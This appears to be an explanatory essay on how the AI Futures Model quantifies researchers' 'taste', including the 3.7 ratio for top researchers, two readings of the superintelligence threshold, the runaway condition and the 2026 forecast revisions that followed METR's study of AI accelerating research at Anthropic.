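Growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Experiment throughput is how fast the company can run experiments, which depends on both coders and computers. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from each unit of training computation. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, a problem Bloom and colleagues documented in computer chips. If β is 0.3, the company needs about 23% more research effort after each doubling of software efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The equations form a loop, because better software raises effective compute, and an AI with more effective compute has better taste.

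In the model, doubling taste doubles research effort, but twice as many coders work only about 1.4 times as fast on the default settings. Even an unlimited number of coders would have to wait for computers to run the experiments. Once AI has automated coding, further progress therefore depends more and more on taste.

### The best researcher as 3.7 ordinary ones

The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher at an AI company and 3.7 to the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a thousand. With the same experiment throughput, a company staffed by copies of the best researcher would have 3.7 times the research effort of one staffed by copies of the median researcher. Taste in the model follows a lognormal distribution, a shape Shockley explained as the result of multiplying several skills together. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median,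 so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The model's announcement does not derive the 3.7 figure. It says the group had already estimated the ratio for an earlier model, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, and warns that only some of the new model's numbers come from data, while the rest are "intuitive guesses".

The multiple of 3.7 is a reasonable guess. A lognormal curve with the 48% spread that Hunter and colleagues found in complex jobs would put the best worker in a thousand at about 4.1 times the median. But the right multiple depends on what a company needs from its researchers. If AI progress depends more on rare breakthroughs than on a steady run of good experiments, 3.7 could be far too low. Similarly, the gap between physicists was much wider for very highly cited papers than for typical ones.

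A lone genius makes almost no difference in the model, contrary to the folk picture. A company's taste is the average taste of its researchers, so in a company of a thousand researchers, replacing a median one with the best one raises the company's taste by less than 0.3%. An AI with the same taste makes an enormous difference, because the company can use it in place of every researcher. The average probably undervalues the best people, who often choose their colleagues' research direction too. The model's developers meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

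### Is superintelligence 51 times the median, or nine?

AI Futures Project calls an AI researcher superintelligent when its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Its definition of general superintelligence applies the same comparison to virtually all cognitive tasks. In that definition, the "median professional" is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. Otherwise the size of the gap would depend on how selective each profession is.

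The group measures these leads in SDs. To place an AI on the scale, we have to imagine drawing researchers without limit from the process that produced the company's real ones, for instance by looking at parallel Earths. The AI's rank among them then converts to a number of SDs on a normal curve. The best human is 3.1 SDs above the median, so a superintelligent researcher must be another 6.2 SDs above that, or 9.3 in all. Since each 3.1 SDs multiplies taste by 3.7, its taste is:

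3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 51

Someone could just as easily apply the definition to taste itself. The best researcher's lead over the median is then 3.7 − 1 = 2.7, and twice that lead is 5.4:

3.7 + (2 × 2.7) = 9.1

Both calculations fit the phrase "twice the gap" and use the same estimate of human genius, yet one superintelligence has more than five times the taste of the other. This is because each SD multiplies taste by the same factor in the first calculation but adds the same amount in the second.

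| SDs above the median | Taste if each SD multiplies | Taste if each SD adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 3.1 (best human) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 9.3 (superintelligent) | 51 | 9.1 |

The two columns are close for humans, so it would take good data to tell them apart. The model's developers have a survey of 12 people, from which they compared how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with how much it rises per SD between the median and the top. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio should be 1. The median answer was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. This gives some support to the multiplying column, but Lifland, one of the developers, advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

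No survey of people could verify the values in the lower rows. Only about one researcher in 10^20 would be 9.3 SDs above the median, equivalent to an IQ of about 240, and 10^20 is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. The figure of 51 therefore comes from extending a curve fitted to human researchers three times as far from the median as any researcher observed.

The model includes a ceiling on taste, so taste rises more slowly than the multiplying column as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The developers consider the simple curve a good approximation near the human range. They also found that the ceiling usually makes little difference to how long AI takes to reach superintelligence. Nobody has been able to observe where the ceiling lies, either.

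### When does progress run away?

AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a runaway in which better taste is enough by itself. After AI has taken over all the research, each doubling of research speed would take less time than the one before, even with no more computers and no better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find:

Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute > β

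In the median case the left side is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. Each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19%, but the company then needs 24% more research effort to keep up its rate of growth. Each doubling of research speed takes longer than the last by this factor:

2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If the first doubling took six months, the next would take a little over seven and the one after that nearly nine. In AI Futures Project's earlier model, the factor was about 0.7, meaning each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. A first doubling of six months would then be followed by one of about four months and one of about three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months if nothing stopped them. In the newer model, doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and the factor is 0.7 or lower in 17%.

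Progress could still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying computers and coding keeps improving. In the middle simulation, AI takes five years to get from automating coding to superintelligence. Two of the model's developers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, thought this was too slow. In December 2025, Lifland's median estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. One of Lifland's reasons was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacture.

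The estimate of human genius directly affects the runaway condition. In the median case, AI gains about 0.4 SDs of taste with each doubling of effective compute, and the 3.7 ratio between the best researcher and the median one determines what those SDs are worth. If that ratio were 5.3 and nothing else changed, the two sides of the condition would be equal, and any higher ratio would turn the median case into a runaway. It is not an extreme view that the best researchers are five or six times as good as ordinary ones, but someone who holds it could get a very different forecast from the same equations.

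The shape of the curve matters even more. If each SD added the same amount of taste, the percentage gain would shrink as AI improved, while ideas would keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Taste alone could not then sustain a runaway for long, whatever the ratio between the best and median researchers. A taste-only singularity requires each SD to keep multiplying taste well beyond the human range.

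The definition of superintelligence affects the forecast more superficially, by changing the threshold an AI has to reach. With the median numbers and the multiplying column, an AI that matches the best human needs about 15 more doublings of effective compute to reach a taste of 51, but only about five to reach 9.1. A forecaster who used the lower figure would predict superintelligence much earlier but expect the same things to happen in the world.

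### The number that matters most

In the model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is most sensitive to how many standard deviations of taste AI gains as effective compute grows. The developers estimated this from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. They think this estimate explains most of the difference between their new model and the faster one behind *AI 2027*.

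It is sensible to estimate how quickly AI will improve at research taste from how quickly it crossed the human range in other fields, but that took decades in chess and only about two years in competition mathematics. Research taste might resemble neither, since it can take weeks to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

Taste may also be harder to keep than the model implies. Researchers learn to judge which experiments will work by seeing the results of earlier ones, their own or other people's. As a field moves on to unfamiliar problems, that experience becomes less useful. During a takeoff the field would be moving faster than ever, so an AI might need many new experiments just to keep its taste from getting worse.

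Several other uncertain inputs could extend the time to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. They include the ratio between the best and median researchers, how much research slows down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments, and how fast research would go with unlimited coders. The developers' 90% range for the last of these runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on when automated coding would arrive, and that he did not trust it very much there either.

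Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, quantify the same feedback loop differently in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling. They then raise their estimate to account for models becoming more capable with the same computation, and express all the gains as an increase in the number of workers. This relies less on a theory of genius, but somebody still has to estimate how many ordinary workers a more capable one is worth.

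Converting taste into a number of researchers can change how large genius appears. The AI Futures Model assumes that many coders working at once speed up the work only by about the square root of their number. If the same were true of researchers, someone with 3.7 times the median taste would be worth about 14 median researchers working in parallel (3.7²). AI Futures Project considers the quality of taste a more natural measure than a headcount. Its approach usefully separates the quality of ideas from the number of people working, but records of how efficiently companies train their models are much easier to find than measurements of taste.

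### What changed during 2026

The first revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The change was based mainly on evidence about coding and had little to do with genius.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forthcoming test of research taste from P-Zero Research persuaded Lifland that AI's taste was improving faster than he had thought. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research tasks whose results can be checked. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio between the best and median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how quickly AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the model for the first time, chose 4.35 and 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his estimates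 of 4 and 3.

The estimates fall on both sides of the runaway condition, even though the differences between them look small. If everything else stayed at its December value, raising the two numbers as Lifland did would make each doubling of research speed take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Halstead's numbers would make each doubling about 8% shorter than the last, and Kokotajlo's about 11% shorter. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same figure for how much better the best researchers are, so in these calculations they differ only on how quickly AI will catch up with those researchers and pass them.

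The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The earlier version had treated the benefit as immediate. With the training time included, the forecast takeoff became somewhat slower. The developers suggest in a note that there may be other delays of this kind that nobody has thought of yet.

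### The November forecasts

In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not expect much evidence about takeoff speeds to appear within a year. The most important evidence so far came out eleven months later, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR studied internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

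The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

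In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

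They reached the 2027 date by several routes, some of which need no estimate of genius at all:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
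| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The two methods that use research taste give the earliest dates. In the typical simulation behind the February date, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Together, the two medians imply that AI would go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best in about five months. That would be several times faster than the same crossing in competition mathematics, where answers are much easier to check. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They could not decide why their model had failed to predict the November figure, which is a reason for caution about its next predictions.

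### Faster researchers or better ones?

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, and this does not reveal how much of the acceleration came from better taste. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Companies improve their models with more computing power as well as better software, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software progress to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, then:

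Speed-up in labour = (speed-up in software progress)²

This gives a figure between four and nine. Cotra raises it to about ten, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve much less than one working ten times as fast, because people working in parallel get in one another's way.

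That comparison describes ordinary researchers with much more time, and does not require AI to have better ideas than theirs. Better taste could produce the same measured acceleration, because the model multiplies taste by throughput, so doubling either one doubles research effort. But the gains from faster coding shrink as researchers wait for computers, while better taste gets more out of every experiment. A forecaster who knows only that progress has doubled cannot tell how much taste or throughput a company has.

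The forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher now depend mainly on the acceleration METR measured and on the assumption that it will continue. Changing the ratio from 3.7 to 3 or 5 would affect them much less than finding that METR had overestimated the acceleration. Assumptions about genius matter far more to what happens afterwards, because how quickly a superhuman researcher leads to superintelligence depends on how much a mind above the human range gains from each further standard deviation. METR's evidence does not cover that gain.

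The step from AI research to other fields depends on another old belief about genius, that it is a general ability. To decide when AI will match top experts in every field, the model estimates how far the AI's research taste must exceed that of the best human researcher. It measures this distance in units of the gap between the median researcher and the best, and so treats breadth as additional skill at AI research. AI Futures Project calls this conversion "very rough". It may work for fields where a better researcher can build better training, but it cannot represent an AI that stays bad at something no matter how good it gets at research.

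Other forecasters accept the evidence but expect less from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report, because the companies had already been describing faster progress for months. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had tried to slow development.

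Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published in November, he said they disagree mainly about the feedback loop. A runaway driven by software requires better AI to keep finding better uses for a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, over many rounds of improvement. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both think the chance is high enough that governments need a plan for it.
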